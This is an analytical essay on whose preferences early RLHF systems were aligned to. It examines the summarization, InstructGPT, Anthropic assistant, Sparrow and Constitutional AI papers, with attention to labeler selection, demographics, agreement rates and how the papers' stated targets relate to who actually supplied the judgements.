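The 2020 study began with a model trained to imitate the summaries that Reddit posters had written of their own posts, then replaced the posters' judgement with that of labelers. The labelers compared the posters' summaries with those of models trained on feedback and mostly preferred the models'. They preferred the smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), in 61% of these comparisons. They preferred a model ten times its size that had only imitated the posters in 43%. For a larger model trained on feedback, the figure was still about 65% after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries.

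One published example is a post by a 20-year-old who is about to go on a first date at the beach. In his own summary he describes himself as "terrified". The trained model's summary uses "a bit nervous and excited", which is closer to the words of the post. By the researchers' criterion, faithfulness to the post, the model's summary is easier to defend. But the poster knew how he felt and may have chosen the stronger word on purpose, while the labelers had only the text to go by.

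The researchers had also removed many of the posters' summaries beforehand. They kept only those between 24 and 48 tokens long, partly to limit the effect of length on the results. Later they used their own reward model to check that the discarded summaries were worse on average.

Ratings of the posters' summaries also depended on who the judges were and how they had been trained. In 2019, labelers overwhelmingly preferred the first three sentences of a post to the poster's summary. In 2020, Stiennon's team reported that this kind of simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts. The labelers' new training probably explains much of the change, but the 2020 team had also filtered the posts and summaries, which may have contributed.

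On news articles, labelers in 2020 still rated the first three sentences above the reference summaries, which came from highlights on the news sites. This time the researchers looked into the 20 of 143 cases where labelers had preferred the copied sentences by 3 points or more on a 7-point scale. In 13 of those 20, the reference summary left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The researchers decided that the labelers' judgements were reasonable. The 2019 labelers may therefore have been partly right about news articles, though not necessarily about Reddit posts. In both studies, the researchers decided whether a surprising preference was a mistake.

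### Designers and the people affected

Stiennon and colleagues described their broader aim as "aligning machine learning algorithms with the designer's preferences". Many applications optimize a simple metric that is only a rough proxy for what the designer intends, and their example was YouTube recommendations that promote click-bait. They hoped that learning directly from human preferences would make such applications "more aligned with human well-being".

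This works if the designer wants people to be well, but a designer who wants them to keep watching could use the same method to make recommendations more addictive. The researchers warned that malicious actors could train models to manipulate people's beliefs or make them dependent on the technology.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" calls deciding what makes a good summary "fairly straightforward", but says that tasks on which people might disagree about correct behavior would need significant care. For those tasks, it says, researcher labels are probably not an appropriate "gold standard", and people from the groups that the technology affects should help define good behavior and serve as labelers.

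To make their labelers' backgrounds more transparent, the researchers published the results of an optional, anonymous survey that 21 labelers answered. Nine identified as White, and 45% gave their nationality as American and 30% as Filipino. About 62% were women, nobody was 60 or older, and about 85% had at least an undergraduate degree. The paper thanks 36 contractors by name, so a good share of them did not answer. If the question is whose judgement the model learned, the survey also covers the wrong people, because the researchers set the standard and chose labelers who met it. The paper has no such survey of the researchers.

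Hagendorff and Fabi rejected the idea that affected groups matter only for more complex tasks. They argued that summarizing systems might come to have a tremendous influence on how people see the world, and that it would be a problem if certain groups were missing from the summaries. Given the survey results, they expected information of interest to elderly or nonbinary people to be underrepresented. Neither paper reports a test of this on these models, but it is plausible, since about two-thirds of the Reddit posts concern relationships, where people of different ages could well disagree about which detail is most important.

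Their remedy, however, would keep the structure that Stiennon's team had built. They wanted handpicked experts to provide the baseline labels, work out criteria until their agreement reached a set threshold, and then bring the labelers into line with them. This would replace one small group's standard with another's, which could improve the summaries but would do little for the groups that are missing.

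It is also debatable how easily a good summary can be defined. Gooding and Mansoor cite an analysis of earlier evaluation studies that found over 200 variations in the terms researchers used in their guidelines for annotators. They add that even trained experts need meetings to reconcile their judgements. Somebody also has to decide how much detail to trade for brevity, a choice the 2020 researchers themselves called "arbitrary".

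### Summarizing whole books

The following year OpenAI applied the procedure to summarizing books, a task too long for researchers or labelers to judge directly, since a labeler took more than 12 hours on average to read a book. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, had a model summarize short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. At each level, labelers compared outputs and judged them only against the text the model had received. Wu and Ouyang's team trained labelers much as Stiennon's team had, and many of the labelers were the same people.

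The 2020 models had learned to write longer summaries because labelers preferred them. Wu and colleagues therefore gave labelers new instructions to treat each summary's length as a budget and judge which summary used its budget better. They reported that length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality. The researchers treated the preference for longer summaries as a distortion to remove, though a reader with more time might have considered it legitimate.

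For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the models'. They agreed on which model-written summaries were better nearly 80% of the time. The best model's summaries were still much worse on average than the labelers'. The labelers had read far more of the material than the researchers could be expected to, so it would have been hard to define success as the researchers' own judgement of each summary. The team described the goal as "good summarization performance as judged by humans".

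They repeated the 2020 warning about defining good behavior by asking, "what or who should we align our models to?" They didn't answer the question for tasks beyond summarization.

### The case for the researchers, and its limits

There is a reasonable case for targeting the researchers' own judgement. In the 2019 study, labelers rated the model's summaries above those written by people, but the model was mostly copying. Someone with a separate idea of quality had to notice this, because a shortcut that labelers like is not a failure if their choices define success.

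The researchers also set the task, so the approach continues the 2017 setup, in which whoever wants the backflip judges it. They had no hourly pay or speed threshold to distract them. They also took responsibility for the standard, because a reader who dislikes the summaries can see from the paper that the goal was the researchers' own taste, and can dispute their ranking of essence above accuracy. That reader would have had less to dispute if the paper had described its goal as "human preferences".

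The case is weaker where the model did not learn the researchers' standard. They listed concision as a quality, but when an improved summary was shorter than the original, the larger reward model preferred it only about 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. Training a model too hard for high scores also made its summaries worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. And the headline results are based on the choices of labelers, who disagreed with the researchers in about a quarter of the comparisons. These are problems with how well the method hits its target, and better reward models or more labels might reduce them.

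The other limit is the researchers' standing to choose, and better methods would not help with it. They hardly needed such standing for an experiment on Reddit posts, because the posters and their readers lost nothing when a lab decided what a good summary was. But OpenAI later reused the procedure for InstructGPT, whose prompts covered much more than summaries. A researcher can often settle whether a summary leaves out the main point by rereading the post, but that doesn't help them decide how a model should answer a question on which its users disagree.

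## Labelers, researchers and customers: the InstructGPT paper

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labelers ranked answers to requests for stories, advertisements, reading lists and rap lyrics, and occasionally for a moral judgement. The researchers no longer gave their own judgement as the goal, as Stiennon's team had for summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they described the people they wanted to satisfy in several ways, depending on the part of the paper:

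| Part of the paper | Wording | Who that is |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | "user intent" | Whoever wrote the prompt |
| Introduction | "a specific group of people" | Mostly the labelers and the researchers |
| Section headed "Who are we aligning to?" | "a set of labelers' preferences" | Labelers, influenced by their instructions, by who gave them, and by working for pay |
| Open questions | "the inferred user intention" | Whoever wrote the prompt, as a labeler understood them |
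| Broader impacts | "a given set of humans" | Left open |

The researchers stated an aim in the abstract and described in the introduction what their training had done. The two are consistent as long as labelers can tell what each user wanted and choose accordingly. The researchers told labelers to do their best to infer this and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They acknowledged that a labeler who reads only the prompt may still misjudge what its writer meant.

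For many prompts, labelers can easily guess what the writer wanted. One of the researchers' illustrative examples is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. A harder example sets up a conversation between a friendly AI assistant and a person who asks to cancel a subscription. The company that writes such a prompt may want to keep a subscriber who wants to leave. The labeler sees the prompt and several possible replies, but not who the company is or how it plans to use the reply.

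The researchers also counted being truthful and avoiding biased, toxic or harmful output among a user's implicit intentions. That is a fair guess about most people, but not about someone who asks for abuse. The researchers tested the models on sentence openings that often lead to toxic text. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. On toxicity, the model mostly did what the prompt asked, which fits the abstract better than it fits the idea that users implicitly want to avoid harm.

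In "Who are we aligning to?", a section that became an appendix in the NeurIPS conference version, the researchers listed four caveats. The first three were that they were aligning the model to the labelers, to themselves (and through them to OpenAI), and implicitly to OpenAI's customers. The fourth was that those customers did not represent everyone else.

### Customers supplied the prompts

The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page where people could try out OpenAI's models directly. The researchers used nothing from customers' finished products, because it was easier to get informed consent in the Playground. Every time a user switched to an InstructGPT model, an alert warned them that OpenAI could train future models on their prompts. Leaving out finished products probably also excluded most of what end users had typed, since end users meet a model through a customer's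 product.

The researchers wrote that they were implicitly aligning to what customers, and in some cases end users, thought the API was valuable for. They gave the example of a customer that wants a model to maximize the time end users spend on its platform, which isn't necessarily what the end users want.

Customers had less influence on the early training than the abstract suggests. According to an appendix of the InstructGPT paper, the sources of the training prompts were:

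| Stage of training | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

The labelers' share of the demonstration prompts is inflated because the researchers often built several training examples out of one instruction. But labelers had to write prompts at the start, since customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. For some of these prompts, labelers imagined what customers would ask, based on the uses people had described when applying for API access. In every labeler-written prompt, the "user" whose intent counted was a labeler.

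Customers were also an unusual group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted people to the API from a waitlist that it had seeded with its own employees. The researchers noted that this biased the group towards the company's networks. The average customer contributed five or six prompts to the reward-model and reinforcement-learning datasets, so each dataset probably included about 5,000 customers. The researchers capped each customer at roughly 200 prompts, which stopped a few heavy users from dominating. At least 96% of the prompts were in English.

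People who chose to try an early InstructGPT model may have cared more about instruction-following than other customers did. To check for this, the researchers also evaluated the models on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. Customers' prompts were used to train the model, but other people judged the answers. The researchers report no test in which customers judged the answers to their own prompts, although that would have been the most direct way to find out whether the model had followed their intent.

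### Researchers set the standard

The researchers wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output. They gave candidates a screening test with four parts:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political content. The researchers had labeled the same texts and measured how often a candidate agreed with them.
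- Candidates ranked several answers to customers' prompts. The researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
- Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced response, and the researchers graded them from 1 to 7.
- Candidates stated the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on the flagging and the ranking, and 6 out of 7 on the written answers. The last part had no right answers, so the researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized results. They included that part because they wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content in many areas, but could not legally hire people by demographic group.

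The agreement cutoff was probably demanding, since two researchers in the 2020 summarization study agreed with each other only 73% of the time, though on a different task. The larger problem is that candidates were scored against the researchers' own labels. Such a test can find people who are sensitive in the same ways as the researchers, but a candidate gets no credit for noticing an insult that the researchers missed. This may hardly matter for text that is plainly violent or sexual, but it could matter for political text or jokes about a particular culture.

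After hiring the labelers, the researchers wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They published excerpts from the final evaluation instructions, which defined a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention. This includes answering the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly. For borderline cases, though, the researchers told labelers to consider which output they themselves would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

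That rule replaces the user's preference with the labeler's. It also assumes that the model is a kind of customer assistant. Only about 8% of the customers' prompts were chat, while 46% asked the model to generate text such as a story or an advertisement. A labeler can imagine having asked for the advertisement, but it is harder to imagine a customer assistant writing a sarcastic chatbot's lines, another of the researchers' examples.

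### Two orders of priority

The researchers also decided what should come first when helping the user conflicts with telling the truth or protecting other people. They had labelers prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". Under the evaluation instructions, a much more helpful answer could still be preferred if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medicine or law.

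The researchers had practical reasons for training on a different priority. A model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some instructions, and how much it should refuse depends on the application. Toxic text could be harmful from a chatbot but useful for building a toxicity filter. The model might also learn to refuse innocent requests. The researchers left these design decisions to future work and allowed the model to produce harmful or dishonest responses when a user asked for them.

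The model's training on harmful requests complicates the claim that InstructGPT followed the researchers' preferences. They deliberately trained it to favor the user, against their own order of priorities. The choice was still theirs, since they could have told labelers to do the opposite. However, readers cannot compare the training and evaluation instructions, because the paper's excerpts cover only the evaluations. In the NeurIPS version, the researchers explained that the full instructions were very long.

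### Labelers chose between answers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. The researchers kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with people working on the task full time. For each prompt, a labeler ranked four to nine answers, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs for the reward model.

To save money, the researchers had only one labeler judge most of the comparisons. If 40 labelers split the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training data equally, each ranked the answers to about 830. The researchers noted that more labels per example would help identify where labelers disagree, and so where a single model is unlikely to satisfy all of them.

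The InstructGPT paper also suggested that the average preference may not always be the right target. It said that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of labelers from that group might deserve more weight. The reward model couldn't weight preferences this way because its input was only a prompt and an answer. Doing so would first require deciding which prompts affect which group, and then finding enough labelers from that group.

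The labelers' preferences also affected the models that the final model was compared with. The researchers used the reward model's scores to select the final versions of the models trained only on demonstrations, the largest of which was the baseline in the main evaluation. They used the same scores to choose the introductory text that made GPT-3 a stronger competitor, and to pick the best versions of two other competitors they had trained on public datasets.

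Labelers made all these choices without knowing where an answer would be used. Early in the project, they marked whether each output was potentially harmful. The researchers dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content, denigrated a protected class, or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

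End users made no labeling decisions themselves, so labelers had to imagine them. In the final evaluation, labelers sometimes had to choose between two similarly helpful answers that were untruthful or harmful in different ways. They were supposed to give a lower rank to the answer that was more likely to harm an end user, or mark a tie if the task didn't make this clear. This rule gave end users some protection.

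Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous demographic survey. About four in ten were Filipino or Bangladeshi, 17% were American, and seven other nationalities had about one respondent each. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and almost 90% had at least an undergraduate degree. The researchers described their labelers as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The survey can only loosely check that description, because it covered fewer than half of the labelers and asked about nationality rather than residence.

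It is hard to tell what these numbers mean for the model. The researchers accepted that contractors' identities, beliefs and cultural backgrounds might affect labeling tasks that rely on value judgements, but they did not report how different groups of labelers chose. They also published no comparable survey of customers, so readers cannot check how closely the labelers, who had to guess users' intentions, resembled the users.

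### What 73% agreement means

Training labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The researchers called this "quite high" for such a complex task when they described their data collection. Under "Who are we aligning to?", they rounded it to 73% and cited it as evidence that labelers "disagree with each other on many examples".

Both descriptions are reasonable, because the same rate can come from very different patterns of disagreement. Suppose that every comparison divides the labelers in the same proportion, with a share $p$ on the larger side. The chance that two of them agree is

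$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This comes to 72.6% when $p$ is about 84%. A model that learned the majority's choice would then please most labelers on every comparison. But labelers would also agree 72.6% of the time if they were unanimous on about 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 55%, where there would be no majority for a model to follow.

The disagreements probably fell somewhere between scattered slips and a consistent difference on certain kinds of prompt. Most comparisons in the training data had only one label, so the data cannot show where. The researchers could have found out by collecting many labels for the same comparisons, as some later researchers did for summaries.

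### Testing the model on other labelers

The results might have depended on these particular 40 people, so the researchers ran two tests. In one, they hired a second group of labelers from the same two vendors. These held-out labelers produced none of the training data and did not take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT models to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. In the main evaluation, labelers had preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

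The held-out labelers also agreed with one another more often than the training labelers did, 77.3% of the time compared with 72.6%. This is surprising, since the training labelers had been tested for agreement with the researchers and one would expect them to be more like-minded. The researchers didn't explain the difference, but the two groups may have judged different material. Most of the training comparisons were between answers likely to be close in quality, because they came from models trained only on demonstrations, while the evaluation included much weaker models such as GPT-3. As with the summaries, easier comparisons alone could account for the higher rate.

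In the other test, the researchers divided the training labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, trained a reward model on four groups, and measured how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. They repeated this with each group left out in turn. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the held-out groups. (An appendix swaps the labels on these two figures.) The reward models' advantage over guessing was therefore about an eighth smaller for new labelers.

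The researchers concluded from these tests that InstructGPT wasn't simply overfitting to its training labelers, which seems right. If the model had mostly learned the quirks of a few dozen people, the unscreened group should have liked it less, and accuracy should have dropped more. But the tests are much weaker evidence about the preferences of a wider public.

One reason is that the new labelers were similar to the original ones. The held-out labelers had signed up with the same two companies for the same sort of paid work, and presumably followed much the same instructions. The five groups in the reward-model test had even more in common, since their members had all passed the screening test and could ask the researchers questions in the chat room. If all of them shared an opinion that most of the public rejects, a reward model could learn it from four groups and correctly predict it in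 the fifth.

The comparison with GPT-3 was also too easy to reveal much about values. In one published example, a French prompt asked for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story requests about other characters, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. People of nearly any age, nationality or political view would choose InstructGPT's answer, but their agreement is little evidence of how they would judge two competent answers to a question about abortion.

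Finally, average figures can hide disagreement on the prompts where people would differ most. Labelers marked only about 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts as requests for a moral judgement. Suppose a new group of people disagreed with the labelers' choice on every one of these prompts and agreed with it on all the others. A reward model with 72.4% accuracy would fall to 27.6% on the moral questions, but its overall accuracy would drop by only half a point, which is less than the 0.9-point margin the researchers reported for unseen labelers. Disagreement over opinions in general would be easier to detect, since 7.7% of the prompts asked for opinionated content.

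The researchers called the held-out test preliminary. They wrote that more work was needed on broader groups of users, and on inputs where people disagree about the desired behavior. A more informative test would have recruited people who differ from the labelers in known ways, and reported their choices separately for the prompts they disagreed on.

### The denial, and the case for going ahead

The researchers wrote that they were not claiming that they, their labelers or their customers were "the right source of preferences". Their stated goal was to show that the technique can align a model to a specific group of people for a specific application. They listed the organization that trains the model, the customers, the end users and the broader population as stakeholders, and thought no system could satisfy everyone's preferences at once.

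For that reason they didn't think inviting more people to take part would be enough. They suggested training models that could adapt to the preferences of different groups, so that people could use a model whose values they endorsed. But they noted that a model that suits one group can still affect people outside it, and that somebody has to decide which groups get a model and how people can opt out of a process that might harm them.

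There is a good case for going ahead on these terms. The earlier argument for leaving open whose preferences a system should follow applies here too, because the method has to work for somebody first. Starting with a small team that the researchers can talk to every day also makes sense. A different team would probably have made similar choices on most of the prompts, which asked for things like stories, lists and rewritten text. Labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, so the technique gave them more of what they wanted.

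The argument is less convincing for prompts where the writer's intent doesn't settle the answer. A person who asks who was the best human who ever lived (one of the researchers' examples of a prompt to GPT-3) wants an answer but hasn't said by what standard. For InstructGPT, labelers supplied the standard, guided by the researchers' instructions, so "user intent" is a poor description of it.

### OpenAI's announcement

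On January 27, 2022, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike announced in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that InstructGPT models were now the default language models on the company's API. They and their colleagues posted the paper on March 4.

Lowe and Leike opened the announcement by claiming that the new models are much better than GPT-3 at following user intentions. Under "Generalizing to broader preferences", they gave much the same caveat as in the paper. They wrote that the procedure aligns the models with the preferences of the labelers and of "us researchers", who guide the labelers through written instructions, feedback on specific examples and informal conversations. They added that these influences do not guarantee alignment with the preferences of any broader group.

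They went further than the four caveats in two places. They named the preferences implicit in OpenAI's API policies as another influence, which makes the company itself a source of preferences as well as its researchers. They also wrote that InstructGPT is biased towards the cultural values of English-speaking people because it learned to follow instructions in English. In the paper, the researchers had mentioned the language of the labelers and the data but had not drawn this conclusion about values.

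The announcement also omits that OpenAI's employees had seeded the waitlist, that customers' interests may conflict with those of end users, and that labelers disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons. Lowe and Leike reported both tests on other labelers but gave no figures, writing only that the reward models "generalize well". They also described the demonstrations as answers to prompts from the API, although labelers had written nearly nine-tenths of the prompts at that stage. They left out the denial that anyone involved was the right source of preferences, but did write that OpenAI must eventually establish responsible and inclusive processes for choosing whose values to follow.

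That denial is easier to accept in a research paper than in a product. An experiment can leave open whose preferences a model should satisfy, but customers who kept the API's default were already using models shaped by the choices of about 40 labelers. OpenAI could reply that there was no more reason to think the old default, GPT-3, represented anyone's preferences. GPT-3 had learned to predict text from the internet, and nobody had selected the people who wrote that text or asked them what a helpful answer looks like.

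## Crowdworkers' judgement and human values: other papers of 2021 and 2022

While OpenAI was working on InstructGPT, Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, described a much wider aim. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted a text-based assistant "aligned with human values", which they took to mean helpful, honest and harmless.

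A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for any details it needs, and suggests a better approach when someone asks, for example, how to build a website in assembly language. An honest one gives accurate information and is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely declines to help build a bomb. The researchers chose these criteria because they were memorable and seemed to cover most of "what we want from an aligned AI". Like the 2017 researchers, they didn't explain who "we" were. They acknowledged that ideas of harm vary across people and cultures, and said that whoever deploys an AI is responsible for how alignment is defined.

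In an appendix, they defined alignment more abstractly, as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes the same way. The definition leaves open which agents an AI system should be aligned to ("users, developers, humanity, etc.") and how to combine rankings that differ. Askell's team thought it very likely that a single AI cannot be maximally aligned with any two people, because their desires or values will conflict somewhere. If one person wants help building a bomb to use against others, for example, an assistant has to side with either that person or the potential victims. By this reasoning, "human values" has to mean one group's values or a compromise among several. The researchers warned that training a model may involve making that choice implicitly.

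Their own assistant reflected the judgement of very few people. Two of the researchers wrote its prompt "in an ad hoc manner", as 14 fictional conversations totalling about 4,600 words, and the language model imitated the assistant in them. In separate experiments on reward models, they used public data that recorded preferences, such as the popularity of answers on Stack Exchange (a family of question-and-answer sites) and edits that Wikipedia users had quickly reversed as vandalism. These data reflect the views of far more people, but only those who vote or edit on such sites.

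Anthropic's researchers also wrote most of the test they used to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in which a model has to pick the better of two responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) later reported that its reward model scored 86% on the test, while people had averaged 75%, according to the developers of PaLM, a Google language model. Anthropic's researchers decided which answers were correct. If the answers had instead recorded what most people prefer, a model could have beaten the average person by always siding with the majority, which most individuals don't do. Some of the items test knowledge. In one, the worse response is a confident account of US presidential elections with subtle errors that many readers would miss. On the other items, a high score probably shows agreement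 with the researchers.

### Workers who used their own intuitions

For their own assistant, Bai and colleagues mostly let the labelers, whom they called crowdworkers, interpret the words helpful and harmless "as they see fit". They wanted to test a training method, and wrote that their goal was not to "define or prescribe" what the words mean.

Each worker chatted with a model and asked it for help with any text-based task. At every turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate task, called red teaming, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful of the two replies. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

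This design avoids a difficulty with InstructGPT, whose labelers had to guess what a stranger wanted. Anthropic's workers judged replies to their own requests, much like the single operator in Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment. But Anthropic paid them to think of requests, so they had less at stake than somebody who needed an answer. They often preferred replies with broken web addresses, which a person who wanted the page would probably have noticed.

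Bai's team chose workers by spot-checking their writing, not by how often they agreed with the researchers. They conjectured that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its replies. They recruited mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, from US-based workers with a "Masters" qualification. About 20 of these workers produced around 80% of the data. The researchers kept those whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied, hired others through Upwork, and ended up with about 30 regular workers.

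Anthropic's researchers hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset that they had checked more carefully. The wisdom of the crowd usually comes from averaging many people's independent answers to the same question, so that their mistakes cancel out. But Anthropic's workers each had their own conversations, so there was little to average until the reward model generalized across similar comparisons. The crowd was also small. If 20 people supplied 80% of all 162,000 comparisons, each made about 6,500 choices on average. The regular workers were also not fully independent, because they shared a chat room where the researchers gave guidance and discussed difficult cases with them.

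Anthropic surveyed both its regular workers and a larger group from Mechanical Turk, who mostly did red teaming:

| | Regular workers | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 28 | 115 |
| White | 68% | 82% |
| Women | 46% | 52% |
| Aged 55 or over | 0% | 16% |
| College degree or higher | 71% | 64% |

Only two of the 143 respondents described themselves as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish, although Hispanic people make up nearly a fifth of the US population. The survey counted each person under one heading, so some Hispanic respondents may have chosen White. The researchers had also tried workers from outside the US, but found considerably lower quality in spot-checks. They did not study the difference systematically.

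### Was 63% agreement poor?

Bai's team later compared the workers' choices with their own on about 320 comparisons and found about 63% agreement, which they called "poor" next to recent similar work. In the summarization study, the main figure for agreement between labelers and researchers was 77%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap, because the standard error on 320 comparisons is under 3 points. Bai's team suspected that their set of comparisons was unusually hard, since their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

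Whether 63% is poor depends on the workers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes, or have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system behaves. Checking labelers against the designers' own labels suits the first role, which Stiennon's team had openly given its labelers. It makes little sense for people who are reporting their own community's views, because they can disagree with the designers without making a mistake.

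Anthropic's project treated its workers partly as people whose own opinions mattered and partly as stand-ins for the researchers. It let them interpret "helpful" for themselves and kept those who disagreed with the researchers, but it called their disagreement "poor". The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, so some of the disagreement was probably carelessness that the model averaged out. The rest may have been a real difference of opinion, but the single agreement figure can't separate the two.

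The workers also had less freedom than "as they see fit" suggests. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful", and in an expanded set of instructions it asked for an assistant that is polite, friendly and humble about important questions, and that refuses highly inappropriate requests. The instructions described a made-up price for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta as a "terrible response". In a later message, Anthropic suggested that its regular workers treat confident inaccuracy as a kind of harm. Most of these rules concern honesty and manners, so workers still had to rely on their own views on other subjects, such as politics.

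The workers also did not decide how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. They judged the two in separate tasks, and the researchers decided how to mix the data. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. By changing how much they emphasized each, the researchers could produce a model that was extremely avoidant on sensitive topics or one that almost always engaged with them.

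The workers' background still seems to have affected the model. Asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, the assistant disclaimed any opinion, then said that every US state allows it and that 60% of Americans support it. Bai and colleagues noted that this focus on the US might be a problem, and thought it likely came from training in English with US-based crowdworkers. They qualified their general results in a similar way, saying that a high reward predicts that people will prefer the model only if the crowdworkers represent those people well.

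### Rules from researchers, verdicts from raters

In September 2022, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind defined harm themselves instead of leaving the definition to labelers. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, they trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer questions, using web searches where they helped. They wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening". The model they started from rarely produced harmful text unless users provoked it, so they took possible failures from the research literature and looked for cases where Sparrow broke the rules. An in-house legal expert advised on the rules about legal, medical and financial advice.

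DeepMind's raters had two tasks. In one, they picked the best of several replies, with no rule to apply. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and judged whether they had succeeded. DeepMind trained separate reward models on the two kinds of data and used both to train Sparrow. After training, Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the conversations in which raters tried to make it. So the raters' preferences determined what counted as a good answer, but the researchers determined what counted as harm.

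The rules left room for judgement, and raters did not always agree on whether Sparrow had broken one. In one conversation, a user described a red, watering eye and asked if it could be an infection. Sparrow replied that according to the internet it could be, and that the user should see a doctor. The researchers gave this as an example of Sparrow avoiding a diagnosis, but the participant had marked it as probably breaking the rule.

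The raters also noticed possible harms that the rules missed. In 566 conversations, participants tried to get Sparrow to do anything harmful. The researchers found 36 of these conversations that might show a harm outside their list. In 31 of the 36, the participant judged the conversation harmful, but the two people who checked it did not agree that it broke any specific rule. Some participants may have been too strict, but a short list is also bound to omit some harms. Glaese and colleagues wrote that theirs would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

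Glaese and colleagues stated that they had not consulted the public. The rules in their study came from the researchers and the experts they consulted. They wrote that a primary goal of using rules was to make room for contributions from many people, including users and affected groups, who can read and object to a rule far more easily than to 162,000 comparisons. The team, which included Iason Gabriel, thought that wider participation would be critical for building agents that are legitimate as well as useful, but that it would not solve every problem. They added that their method could enforce harmful rules as easily as beneficial ones, so developers must address who controls the rules, whether affected people share in that control, and whether those people can see which rules are in force.

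### Principles without human labels for harm

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) entirely replaced human labelers' judgements about harm with feedback from an AI model, based on a short list of principles that the researchers wrote. They chose the word "constitutional" partly to make the point that developers "cannot avoid choosing some set of principles", even if these stay "hidden or implicit". Gabriel had argued much the same two years earlier.

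The description fits Anthropic's previous project, in which thousands of individual choices implied principles that nobody had written down. A written list is more transparent, which was one of the researchers' aims. They also wanted to avoid collecting new human labels every time they changed the objective. This saves time and money, but it lets a developer change what counts as harm without involving anyone else. The target is then the researchers' own judgement, as it was for summaries, except that they have written it down.

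A year later, in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tested whether a model could learn general ethical behavior from a single, much broader principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They concluded that both general and specific principles are useful. The principle refers to all of humanity, but an AI model, rather than human labelers, decided which of two answers was better for humanity, and its idea of what is good for people came from its earlier training.

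### Humanity as the stated target

OpenAI had been using equally broad language since 2018. In its charter, OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), a post from that August, set out the aim of making AGI "aligned with human values". Such phrases had very different training data behind them, or none:

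| Source | Wording | Whose judgements the training used |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | "benefits all of humanity" | None, since the charter is about who should benefit |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | "aligned with human values" | Two researchers for the prompt; users of public websites for most of the reward-model data |
| Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | "Alignment with Human Values" (a heading) | Mostly about 20 US workers |
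| OpenAI's post, August 2022 | "aligned with human values" | About 40 contractors, in the case of InstructGPT |
| Kundu and colleagues, 2023 | "do what's best for humanity" | An AI model |

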